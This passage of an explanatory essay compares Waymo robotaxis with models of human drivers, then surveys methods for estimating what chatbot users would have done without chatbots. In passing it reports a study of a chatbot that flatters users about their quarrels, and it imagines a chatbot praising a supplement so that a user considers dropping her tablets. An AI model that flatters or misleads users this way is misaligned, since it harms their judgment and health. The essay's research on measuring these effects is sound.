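### Where the 14 mph comes from

Waymo didn't name its model and, according to a news report quoted by Boing Boing, released no specific analysis of this crash. The model was probably NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is a computer model of a reference driver who is attentive and unimpaired. It models how that driver would respond in a given traffic conflict, a situation in which somebody has to brake or swerve urgently to avoid a collision.

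The model first estimates when the driver would respond. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* measures response time from the moment something violates the driver's expectations, such as a child appearing from behind a parked car. The response time depends on how fast the situation develops. People respond quickly when the car in front brakes hard, but take longer when a danger builds gradually. Waymo fitted this part of the model to recordings of ordinary driving, including crashes and near-crashes.

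The second step is the evasive manoeuvre. In NIEON, braking increases at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², so the model reaches full braking in just over a quarter of a second. Both values also come from human crashes and near-crashes. The model also simulates braking while swerving to the left or right.

These values allow a rough check of the Santa Monica claim. Slowing from 17 to 14 mph at NIEON's braking rate takes about 7 feet, and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 13 feet. If Waymo's car braked the way the model does, it must have started about 6 feet earlier. A car at 17 mph covers 6 feet in a quarter of a second, so braking that much sooner would account for the entire difference between 6 and 14 mph.

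The estimate is very sensitive to the assumed response time. If the human driver had responded a tenth of a second sooner, the contact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph, and if the driver had responded a tenth of a second later, it would have been about 16 mph. NIEON uses one estimated response time for each situation, although real people's response times vary. A range would have been more informative than the single figure of 14 mph.

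Waymo's researchers also ran NIEON on reconstructions of the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that they had earlier used to test the company's software (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*). An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The researchers put Waymo's software in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 cases the software had to brake or swerve urgently, and the researchers ran NIEON on the same 16.

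| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions in 16 could easily be luck. The injury figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because the software left less than half as much risk as NIEON did (7% compared with 16%) and did better in every case. But the test used Waymo's own simulator and its own model of a human driver. Waymo also first released these figures in 2022, so they aren't evidence about its current software.

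### A driver who would have slowed down earlier

NIEON models a human's response only after the conflict begins. Until then, the simulated driver does what the self-driving car did, including driving at the same speed. In the Santa Monica comparison, the attentive human approaches the queue of cars at 17 mph because Waymo's car did. The model can't represent a driver who had already slowed to 12 mph after seeing children and a crossing guard.

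Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON measures only collision avoidance, the emergency response once trouble has started. It does not measure conflict avoidance, which keeps a driver out of trouble. Their examples of conflict avoidance include obeying the speed limit and dealing with things that block the driver's view.

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that this makes the model a poor guide to whether a crash was avoidable. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he says the right comparison is a careful and competent driver who adjusts to risks that are already apparent. A child stepping out from between cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event, so such a driver would be ready for it. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.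 He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route.

The same braking values show how much the approach speed matters. Suppose that an attentive driver takes one second to respond, and that the girl comes into view about 32 feet away, the distance at which a car going 17 mph would hit her at Waymo's figure of 14 mph. In the table, only the approach speed changes.

| Speed when the girl comes into view | Speed at contact |
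|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph (no time to brake) |
| 20 mph | just under 20 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph |
| 14 mph | stops about a foot short |
| 12 mph | stops about 6 feet short |

The one-second response time is an assumption, and the results depend on it. If the response time is anywhere from half a second to a second and a half, the driver at 15 mph hits her at between 3 and 9 mph, and the driver at 12 mph always stops in time. An attentive person who had slowed to 12 mph would therefore have done better than Waymo's car, despite reacting more slowly.

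If Waymo's figures are right, its car would probably not have hit the girl had it been going 15 mph, the limit on the stretch of road it had left 40 feet earlier. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached her, so the square of its speed fell by 253 (17² − 6²). The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car that started at 15.9 mph, since 15.9² is also about 253. She might also have got clear, because she was crossing from the car's left and was almost past it when it hit her, near its front-right headlight according to NTSB.

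A car that drives more slowly near schools at drop-off time is also a feasible safer design, since it needs no new sensors or faster reactions. It would add a few seconds to some trips. Whether Waymo should have programmed its cars that way before the crash depends partly on what it knew about such places, which is part of what NHTSA is asking.

Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, defends Waymo by comparing it with the people who actually drive past schools. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he points out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The top rows of the table support him, since even a driver doing a legal 25 mph would have hit the girl before braking. Riggs and Koopman can both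 be right, because Riggs is describing what many drivers do, while Koopman is describing what a driver ought to do.

Leaving out the approach to a conflict can also make the comparison less favourable to Waymo. In the Chandler simulations, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. The comparison with NIEON excludes those cases because there was no conflict for the model to respond to. A full comparison would also need a model of how a careful person drives before a conflict arises.

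### Waymo's newer model

Waymo now has a model, ReD (Reference Driver), that could in principle do this. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026) describes the research behind it, which Waymo carried out with Delft University of Technology. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo.

The model repeatedly predicts many paths the other vehicle might take. It gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road, until the other vehicle starts breaking them. It then scores the driver's current plan against preferences such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane, keeping to a desired speed and not braking harshly. A bad score adds to a running total that the researchers call surprise. Once the total reaches a threshold, the model searches for a better plan.

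In one simulation, for example, the car ahead brakes suddenly. The model takes 0.6 seconds to register the change, because a driver can't see a small change in speed at a distance. Surprise takes another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and the driver's foot takes 0.2 seconds to move to the brake. The total response time is therefore 1.4 seconds, which nobody had to specify in advance.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model to match human behaviour in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car drifting across the road. They then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path at a junction. They compared it with 26 people in a driving simulator for each of two versions of the junction. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs, and it crashed often in the version where people did. This is good evidence that the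 model describes how people respond to other cars, but none of the three situations involved a pedestrian.

Waymo says in its announcement that ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. The announcement doesn't mention Santa Monica or Koopman, but this claim seems to be the closest Waymo has come to answering his criticism. The published tests don't yet show that the model anticipates risks well, since they all begin with another vehicle doing something dangerous. Schumann and colleagues report that the value of gaining information affects the model's behaviour when its view is limited, which is relevant to a child hidden behind a car. But the model is also designed to keep to a desired speed, so whether it would slow down outside a school depends on how the analyst sets that speed and weighs it against the danger.

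Waymo also calls ReD a "careful, competent" driver. The model is realistic because it reproduces what ordinary people did in a simulator, including their mistakes. When an oncoming car drifted toward the driver, most participants crashed, and so did the model in 82% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans cut that to 52%, but the researchers kept the more limited version because it was closer to human behaviour. That is the right choice for predicting what a person would do, but a regulator might reasonably expect more from a careful driver than from the typical participant.

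A United Nations regulation on automated driving refers to how far a "competent and careful human driver" could minimise risk, and it includes two driver models for deciding which crashes were preventable. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) ask how competent and careful those models are. If a model responds too slowly, it will classify preventable crashes as unpreventable, and a self-driving car could pass the test without driving carefully.

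### The average driver and better ones

The average driver is a sensible baseline for estimating how many crashes a city would have without self-driving cars, because drunk and distracted people would still be on the road. But it is a poor baseline for the risk a sober passenger would face if she drove herself.

Suppose attentive drivers cover 95% of all miles and have one crash per million, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and have ten. The average is:

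(0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45

A self-driving car with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 17% less often than the average driver and 20% more often than an attentive one. Replacing all drivers with it would reduce crashes, but replacing only the attentive drivers would increase them.

Estimating the attentive driver's crash rate is difficult. In 2021 Goodall proposed calculating it from recordings of everyday driving, using only periods free of risky behaviour. Scanlon and colleagues object that preventing one risky habit doesn't turn people into model drivers. They cite a study that found drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else distracting. This is a strong reason to doubt that a phone ban would prevent every phone-related crash, but it matters less for estimating how well people drive when they are paying attention.

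Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% below its benchmark for average human drivers, so comparing it with attentive drivers instead may not change the overall verdict. Attentive drivers would match Waymo's rate only if removing drinking, distraction and similar lapses eliminated 82% of human drivers' injury crashes, and attentive drivers still get hit by others. For a company with a rate only 20% below the benchmark, the choice of baseline could easily reverse the result.

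The car matters as well as the driver. Human crash statistics cover both old and new vehicles, and Scanlon and colleagues cite insurance studies showing that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce rear-end crashes. Someone considering buying a self-driving car would probably otherwise buy a new conventional one, so she should compare it with new cars, whereas someone choosing between a robotaxi and the ten-year-old car in her garage should compare the robotaxi with that older car. The average car will also become safer as older cars leave the road, so a fixed human benchmark will gradually make self-driving cars look better than they should.

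For a city deciding what to spend money on, the alternative to self-driving cars may be public transport. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, but argues that public transport is the better standard. It cites Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, who reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. At that ratio, a self-driving car would have to cut the death rate by 90% to be as safe for its occupants as a bus or train.

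Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death doesn't show that it is as safe as public transport. The figure is based on crashes per vehicle mile and includes harm to people outside the car, whereas Litman compares deaths among people travelling. Public transport is the no-use baseline only for trips that people could and would make that way. Streetsblog also complains that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than those of Uber and Lyft. That complaint applies whichever human driver they replace, because empty cars add traffic.

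### One crash and a whole fleet

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, thinks single crashes get too much weight. In *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, says people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year. He wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection" and officials to judge the cars on data from millions of miles rather than on a viral video or isolated incident.

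Koopman thinks almost the reverse: statistics won't win public acceptance, and companies have to show that their cars did better than a human driver would have in each crash. Taken literally, this test is too demanding. A fleet that prevents 90 crashes and causes 10 new ones does a lot of good, but it fails Koopman's test ten times. Human drivers would fail it too if we compared each of their crashes with what a different driver would have done.

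Engineers call these two standards positive risk balance and the absence of unreasonable risk. As Scanlon and colleagues describe them, the first requires the system as a whole to do less harm than human drivers, while the second applies to a particular event or hazard. A fleet can meet the first standard and fail the second. Waymo's low overall crash rate is a good reason to keep its cars on the road after the Santa Monica crash, but it is no reason to leave their speed near schools unchanged.

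School buses are a clearer case because a car shouldn't pass a stopped school bus however well it drives elsewhere, so no human crash rate is needed to judge it. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars could pass buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times.

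A single crash is most useful when investigators can identify a change that would have prevented it and would prevent others. They then need to check the change for side effects. A car that braked for every parked vehicle might avoid hitting the next child but cause several rear-end collisions. Waymo could test a lower speed near schools by replaying its past trips in simulation and counting both kinds of collision. Replaying a chatbot conversation is much harder because the user's next message depends on the chatbot's reply.

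### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be far safer than the average driver. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risks for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. To be as acceptable as a human-driven car, a self-driving car had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

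Waymo's injury crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, which would meet the first of these standards if people thought about injuries in the same way. It falls far short of the second, a hundredfold improvement. But that figure expresses a hope, and survey respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety. Someone who says she wants a hundredfold improvement might still choose a robotaxi over a tired human driver.

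Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find out why people make such demands. They identified two biases. People tend to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform well, and most people think they drive better than average. A car that is somewhat safer than the average driver therefore seems to them less safe than their own driving. The researchers found both hard to overcome and warned that these biases could delay a technology that saves lives.

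Not all of this is bias, though. In the invented example above, 95% of driving is safer than average, because a small amount of very dangerous driving raises the average crash rate. An attentive driver who refuses a car with 1.2 crashes per million miles is choosing correctly for herself, but she would be wrong to conclude that nobody else should use it. The surveys would be more informative if they also measured how safely each participant drives.

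### The cost of waiting

If people insist on nearly perfect self-driving cars, others may die while they wait. In a RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) estimated how many. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer, under many different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short run and in all of them in the long run. In some cases it saved hundreds of thousands more.

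The result depends on whether the cars keep improving after their release. If 36,000 people die on the roads each year and self-driving cars do a tenth of all driving, cars that are 10% safer would save 360 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,240. If the better cars take five years to arrive, releasing the early ones saves 1,800 people before then. If the early cars never improve, the stricter policy would make up that difference less than eight months after the better cars are released. If the early cars improve steadily and are 90% safer by the fifth year, early release saves about 9,000 people and the stricter policy never makes up the difference.

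Improvement after release is more plausible for self-driving cars than for most products because their software can be updated, although the school bus recall shows that an update can fail to fix a known fault. The argument for early release also depends on the early cars replacing average driving. In the invented example, a car 10% safer than average would have about 1.3 crashes per million miles, so attentive drivers would be at greater risk in it than when driving themselves. But many self-driving taxi passengers might otherwise drive home drunk, which would make early release more beneficial.

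Public reaction could also change the calculation. Koopman thinks that Waymo's first clearly at-fault death could threaten the company's existence, and perhaps the whole industry's. If a preventable death led governments to ban self-driving cars for ten years, releasing them early could lead to more deaths than a short delay would. This risk also gives companies a reason to fix simple faults before they kill someone. For example, Waymo could have made its cars slow down outside a school at drop-off time without delaying its service.

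## Estimating what users would have done without a chatbot

Police records of crashes by human drivers provide a baseline for robotaxis, but nobody keeps a similar record of what people do without chatbots. If a woman asks a chatbot about a supplement, we don't know whether she would otherwise have searched the web, asked her sister or dropped the subject. The outcome is also harder to observe. A crash has a definite time and visible damage, but a false belief about the supplement may not affect what she does until months later, when she has also heard about it from other people.

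People also choose whether to use a chatbot, so users already differ from non-users. *Living with AI Companions (2026)* followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. The chatbots may have made people unhappy, or unhappy people may have been more likely to keep talking to them. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, raise the same doubt about earlier research on Replika, a companion chatbot, and add that a third factor, such as a bereavement, could cause both the distress and the use. Researchers can pair each user with a similar non-user, as *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions (2025)* does with Reddit posts, but they can match people only on what the posts reveal.

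The researcher Ben Tappin argues that no comparator is right for every purpose, but that to learn how chatbots affect individuals and society, we should compare chatbot use with what people would otherwise have been doing.

Tappin applies this to a study in *Science* in which people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. The study measured the effect of flattery well, but it didn't show whether users would have been better off without the chatbot, because many of them would have taken the quarrel to a spouse or a friend, who might have flattered them just as much. The study also compared chatbots' replies with people's, but most of those people were strangers on Reddit or advice columnists, whom few users would have consulted.

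### Adding up the alternatives

Tappin's comparison can be written as a formula:

net effect = outcome with the chatbot − Σ (shareₖ × outcomeₖ)

k stands for one alternative, such as a web search. Shareₖ is the share of users who would have turned to it, and outcomeₖ is the rate at which those users would then have had the bad outcome. Σ means adding the results for all the alternatives.

In the supplement case, suppose that people end up with a false belief after 15% of searches, 30% of talks with friends and 40% of cases where they ask nobody. The table shows two possible mixtures of users.

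| Alternative | Rate of false belief | Share in mixture A | Adds to A | Share in mixture B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 15% | 50% | 7.5 | 80% | 12 |
| A friend | 30% | 25% | 7.5 | 10% | 3 |
| No inquiry | 40% | 25% | 10 | 10% | 4 |
| Total without the chatbot | | | 25% | | 19% |

Mixture A produces the 25% in the running example, so the chatbot's 20% is an improvement of 5 points. In mixture B, the same chatbot makes things worse by 1 point. If the users who wouldn't have searched split evenly between the other two options, the verdict changes when 75% of users would have searched:

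0.15s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.20, so s = 0.75

A survey that put the share at 70%, give or take 10 points, would therefore leave it unclear whether the chatbot helps or harms.

The rates have to describe the people who use the chatbot. The 15% might come from a study of people who search the web today, and they may be more careful than chatbot users. If the rate of false beliefs is 20% for chatbot users who would otherwise have searched, the total for mixture B rises from 19% to 23%, and the chatbot looks beneficial again.

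Each alternative should also include everything the person would have done without the chatbot. If someone asks a chatbot and then sees a doctor anyway, the right comparison is between seeing the doctor after a chat and seeing the doctor without one. Treating the chat as a replacement for the doctor would exaggerate the harm.

Users can also do better on average while one group does worse, as happened with the users who take prescription medicines. If the chatbot misleads 20% of every group, the users in mixture A who would have searched are misled 5 percentage points more often than they would have been without it.

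### Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

A randomised trial solves the problem of self-selection, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. But the researchers choose what the control group does, and that may not resemble what users would have done without the chatbot. In a supplement trial, they would find that the chatbot raised false beliefs by 5 points if they told the control group to search the web, but lowered them by 20 points if the control group looked nothing up. Both results could be correct, but neither is the net effect in mixture A.

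In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)*, one group talked to Replika and the other played word games. This gave both groups a daily task, which helps isolate the effect of talking to a chatbot. But hardly anyone who opens Replika would otherwise have played word games. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT (2025)* reports a trial in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. The trial can show which configuration is better for users, but not whether they would be better off without ChatGPT.

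Being assigned to use a chatbot also differs from choosing to use one. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing subjects such as their health with GPT-4o. A representative sample helps predict what would happen if everyone sought advice this way, but it is less useful for estimating the effect on current users because it includes people who would never have asked a chatbot and may have had no pressing problem that day.

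One remedy is to recruit people who are about to use a chatbot, ask a random half of them not to, and let that half do whatever they like instead. This control group chooses alternatives in their natural proportions, so its rate of false belief estimates the whole sum in the formula, even if researchers never learn what share of people chose each alternative.

A randomised trial that keeps chatbots from a control group is hard to run for long. Gilbert, a researcher who studies how people hand mental work to tools, told Nautilus that denying people access to a technology in a long-term randomised trial would be "unethical". People in the control group could also open a chatbot on their phones.

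### Encouraging people instead of assigning them

Researchers can avoid denying anyone access by randomly encouraging some people to use a chatbot and leaving the rest alone. The encouragement might be a free subscription or a short lesson. Suppose that it raises the share of people who ask the chatbot about supplements from 40% to 60%, and that false beliefs fall from 23% to 22% across the whole encouraged group. Only the extra 20% changed what they did, so the effect on them is:

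(22% − 23%) ÷ (60% − 40%) = −5 percentage points

This calculation requires that the encouragement affects beliefs only by increasing use. If the lesson also teaches people to be sceptical of health claims, it will reduce false beliefs even among people who never open the chatbot, and after the division, five times that reduction will be wrongly counted as an effect of the chatbot. The result also applies only to people who use the chatbot only if encouraged, who may differ from people who would use it anyway and people who never would. The study also has to be large, because an effect diluted to a fifth of its size takes about 25 times as many participants to detect.

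*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) describes two experiments along these lines. Noy and Zhang asked a random half of the people in a writing experiment to sign up for ChatGPT and explained how it could help them. Chen and Yang gave randomly chosen Chinese internet users tools for bypassing censorship. Access alone didn't increase demand for uncensored news, but access with encouragement changed what people knew and believed. Researchers need to check that their encouragement increases use, because they can't measure the effect of use if nobody takes up the offer. Neither experiment measured the social effects of chatbots, and this design seems largely untried for that purpose.

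### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also pay people who already use a technology to give it up for a while. Economists have done this with social media, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to chatbots. According to that paper, people in the social media experiments did more offline and reported better well-being.

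Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid both groups $40 a week, one to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other for only 1 day. Because both groups had to abstain, participants were less able to guess what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from their phones.

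This comes closer to the no-use baseline than most trials do, because participants chose for themselves what to do instead of using AI. The 14-day group met more people and became slightly less lonely relative to the other group, with no significant change in how long they worked. In 7.7% of their written answers, people said they had turned to friends, family or colleagues for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. That figure doesn't measure the share of AI conversations that had replaced a talk with a person, because the question was about changes in participants' social lives, and someone who went back to searching the web had no particular reason to mention it.

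The participants may not be typical users. The researchers screened 7,900 people, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Someone who relied on a chatbot for company every night would probably have wanted more, so the experiment may have missed the users whom chatbots help or harm most.

Dropouts could also bias the comparison if lonely people were more likely to leave one group than the other. About 14% of the 14-day group left before the final survey, compared with 26% of the 1-day group, possibly because the first group stood to earn an $80 bonus and the second $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the data to allow for dropouts, but reweighting corrects only for differences that they measured. Of the people who stayed in the 14-day group, 81% fully complied, so the measured effect is probably somewhat smaller than the effect of stopping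 completely.

The experiment also measured the effect of giving up every AI assistant at once. That is the right comparison for judging how AI assistants affect people's lives. To judge ChatGPT alone, researchers should block only ChatGPT, since many of its users would use Claude or Gemini instead.

Going two weeks without a chatbot also differs from never having had one. The difference between the groups in how many people they met each day grew over the two weeks, so the participants may still have been adjusting at the end. Loneliness fell further among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. Giving a chatbot to a newcomer and taking one away from an established user may therefore not have equal and opposite effects.

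Smaller studies can describe in more detail what people do without a chatbot. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed ten office workers in South Korea who avoided chatbots for four days, kept diaries and then gave interviews. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show how common each alternative to a chatbot is, but it can help researchers decide which ones to ask about in a larger study.

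### Bans, outages and withdrawn features

Sometimes a government or a company takes a chatbot away from everyone, including people who would never volunteer for an experiment. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They subtracted the change in output in the other two countries from the change in Italy, so that they wouldn't mistake a slow week across Europe for an effect of the ban.

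For programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. The researchers found no clear effect on programmers without an affiliation, or on most other measures of output. At the same time, Italians searched more for virtual private networks and used Tor more, both of which can get round a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky think people probably lost time looking for a way round the ban. If so, the drop in output came from the disruption and is weak evidence of how Italians would have worked had ChatGPT never existed.

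When some people evade a ban, its average effect also understates the effect on those who lost access. *Beyond Code (2025)* estimates that the ban immediately reduced Italian users' productivity by 8.7%, and explains that this average includes people who still had access. If half of the users got round the block and were unaffected, productivity among the rest fell by about 17%.

Outages are usually short, but they come without warning, so people can't prepare for them or choose to take part. Someone who can't reach a chatbot for three hours may just wait, which doesn't tell us whom she would ask if it were permanently unavailable. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, examines Reddit discussions of ChatGPT's outage in December 2024. People who calmly phoned a friend instead would have had less reason to post.

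Withdrawn features raise a further problem, because losing something can hurt even people who would have been better off never having it. After the Italian authorities objected to Replika in February 2023, the company removed erotic role play for users worldwide, then restored it for existing users the following month. De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in a Replika community before and after the removal and found more signs of mourning and poor mental health afterward. This is good evidence that the removal hurt people, but not that Replika had been good for them, since people can also feel distress when they give up something harmful, such as cigarettes.

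In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 30 events on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, new restrictions and model changes. They used posts from before each event and from other Reddit communities to predict how people would have posted if nothing had changed. Anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal language rose immediately after the events. However, unless users lost access completely, the researchers included an event only if news reports or other documents showed that users had reacted badly. Choosing events this way makes an average increase in distress more likely, so the results don't show how users respond to a typical change.

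Age limits could allow a better comparison. In late 2025, Character.AI, a platform for talking to fictional characters, limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended their access to it by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Users aged 17 and a half are much like users who have just turned 18, but only the older group was allowed to continue. Researchers could ask both groups how they spent their evenings before and after the change. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation (2026)* notes how easily young people can sign up with a false age. The rule might therefore reduce use only weakly, and researchers would have to divide the difference in how the two groups' evenings changed by the difference in how their chatbot use changed. There doesn't seem to be any published study of what teenagers did instead.

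### Asking people, and watching what they browse

The most direct way to find out what people would have done is to ask them. A West Health survey of more than 5,500 Americans in late 2025 comes fairly close to this. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 59% said one reason was that they prefer to do their own research before seeing a doctor, and 56% said one reason was that they prefer to do it afterward. Many users therefore seem to use chatbots in addition to seeing a doctor, but these answers don't show how they would have done the research without AI.

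General surveys also don't measure what share of chatbot users would have turned to each alternative. YouGov found that Americans most often look first to search engines (24%) and healthcare professionals (22%) for health information, but those figures describe the whole public. Chatbot users may include many people who can't afford a doctor or are too embarrassed to see one, and their alternatives would have been different.

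As Tappin points out, surveys record memories and intentions, which can be poor guides to behaviour. People may say they would have asked a doctor because that answer sounds responsible. A better survey would ask about one conversation soon after it ended: "If this hadn't been available, what would you have done in the next hour?" Researchers could then block the chatbot for some respondents and see whether they did what they had predicted. Tappin also suggests borrowing two methods from research on social media, time-use diaries and short prompts during the day, since both rely less on memory.

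Browsing records show what people did without relying on their memory. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopted ChatGPT spent less time on search and news sites and more on leisure sites, while their total time on productive tasks stayed the same. The paper also summarizes other research, which found that people make fewer Google searches for information after adopting chatbots, but no fewer searches for a particular website.

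Households may adopt ChatGPT because something in their lives has changed, such as a new course or a lost job, and that change would also affect their browsing. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at browsing from before ChatGPT existed. They scored each household on how much time it had spent on sites whose functions a chatbot could perform, and treated a high score as a kind of encouragement to adopt ChatGPT. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

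An effect of 2.5 percentage points on adoption is small, and dividing by it multiplies any difference between high- and low-scoring households by 40, including differences that have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The main estimate is that adoption made leisure browsing about four and a half times as long, which would correspond to a difference of only about 4% between households one standard deviation apart in score. Other factors could easily cause a difference that small, even after the researchers' adjustments for age, income, region and earlier browsing.

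Estimates of what users would have done without a chatbot depend heavily on the comparison group. Search Engine Journal describes a Bocconi University analysis of households that gained access to ChatGPT's search feature. Their ordinary searches fell by 9.4% compared with households that had never used ChatGPT or Claude, but by only 4.9% compared with ChatGPT users who got the feature two months later. The second comparison is fairer because both groups had already chosen to use ChatGPT. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary (2026)*, which studies the same expansion, finds no detectable overall change in searches among households that were already using ChatGPT without an account. Searches did fall among the households in this group that had previously searched less.

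Other results from the same kind of data also conflict. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht in which adopters' searches stayed the same for about five months, which suggests that short studies can miss substitution. Firullo (2026) finds that people visit more websites after adopting chatbots and aren't abandoning search engines. Chatbots may give people more to look up, or people may start using chatbots when they already have more to look up.

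Knowing exactly how much searches fell isn't enough to calculate the share of chatbot conversations that replaced a search. Suppose a household asks a chatbot ten questions a week and makes three fewer searches. The chatbot replaced searching for three of the ten questions if each would have taken one search, but for only one if each would have taken three. The household might have asked a friend the remaining questions or not asked them at all, and a record of web pages can't distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues' data also leave out mobile phones, on which people may well ask their more personal questions. None of these records show what people ended up believing.

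### Replaying a conversation

A chatbot conversation leaves a complete transcript, so researchers can go back to any point and change a single reply, continue with a different model, or replace the person with a simulated user.

Changing one reply isolates its effect on what the chatbot does next, as in the earlier experiment that swapped a concerning message for a safer one. Giving the transcript to another model shows whether that model would have replied better at the same point. *Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* makes a related comparison of psychological safety across successive GPT models. Users had complained that the models that replaced GPT-4o were cold, and the paper checks this complaint against the models' behaviour rather than the users' feelings of loss.

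A fixed transcript is reliable for testing only one reply from a new model. Suppose a user writes "So I can stop taking my tablets?" because the original chatbot has just praised a supplement. If the new model advises caution instead, she would never have written that message, so including it tests the model on a conversation that couldn't have happened.

Simulated users can respond to whatever the chatbot writes. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations (2026)* gives them personas. MIT Media Lab builds its simulated conversations from scenarios with people of different backgrounds, and a language model scores the results. Researchers can run thousands of these conversations without exposing anyone to harm, including conversations about suicide that no ethics board would let them stage with vulnerable people.

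The results of simulating users depend on how realistic the simulated users are. If a simulated user responds as the real person would 90% of the time, and a single different response changes the course of the conversation, the chance of staying on course for ten messages is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Predicting an average doesn't require matching any particular person, but simulated users do need to get upset, change their minds and lose interest about as often as real people do. Waymo's researchers checked their simulated driver against people in a driving simulator. A similar check here would give simulated users the first half of many real conversations and compare their later messages with those the real users wrote.

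Replays are best suited to comparing a chatbot with a safer version of itself or with rival models. They can't supply the no-use baseline, because the conversations users would have had with friends instead never took place, so there are no transcripts of them. Researchers could partly estimate this baseline by asking users' friends to answer the same questions without seeing the chatbot's replies. These answers would reflect what friends say better than answers from strangers on Reddit, but they wouldn't help estimate how often users would have asked their friends.

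### When the alternatives change

All the methods so far treat the alternatives to a chatbot as fixed, but chatbots can change them. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults said they use chatbots. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, in answer to a slightly different question. Tappin imagines a world in which nearly everyone has a chatbot and the friend you would have called is unavailable because she is talking to hers.

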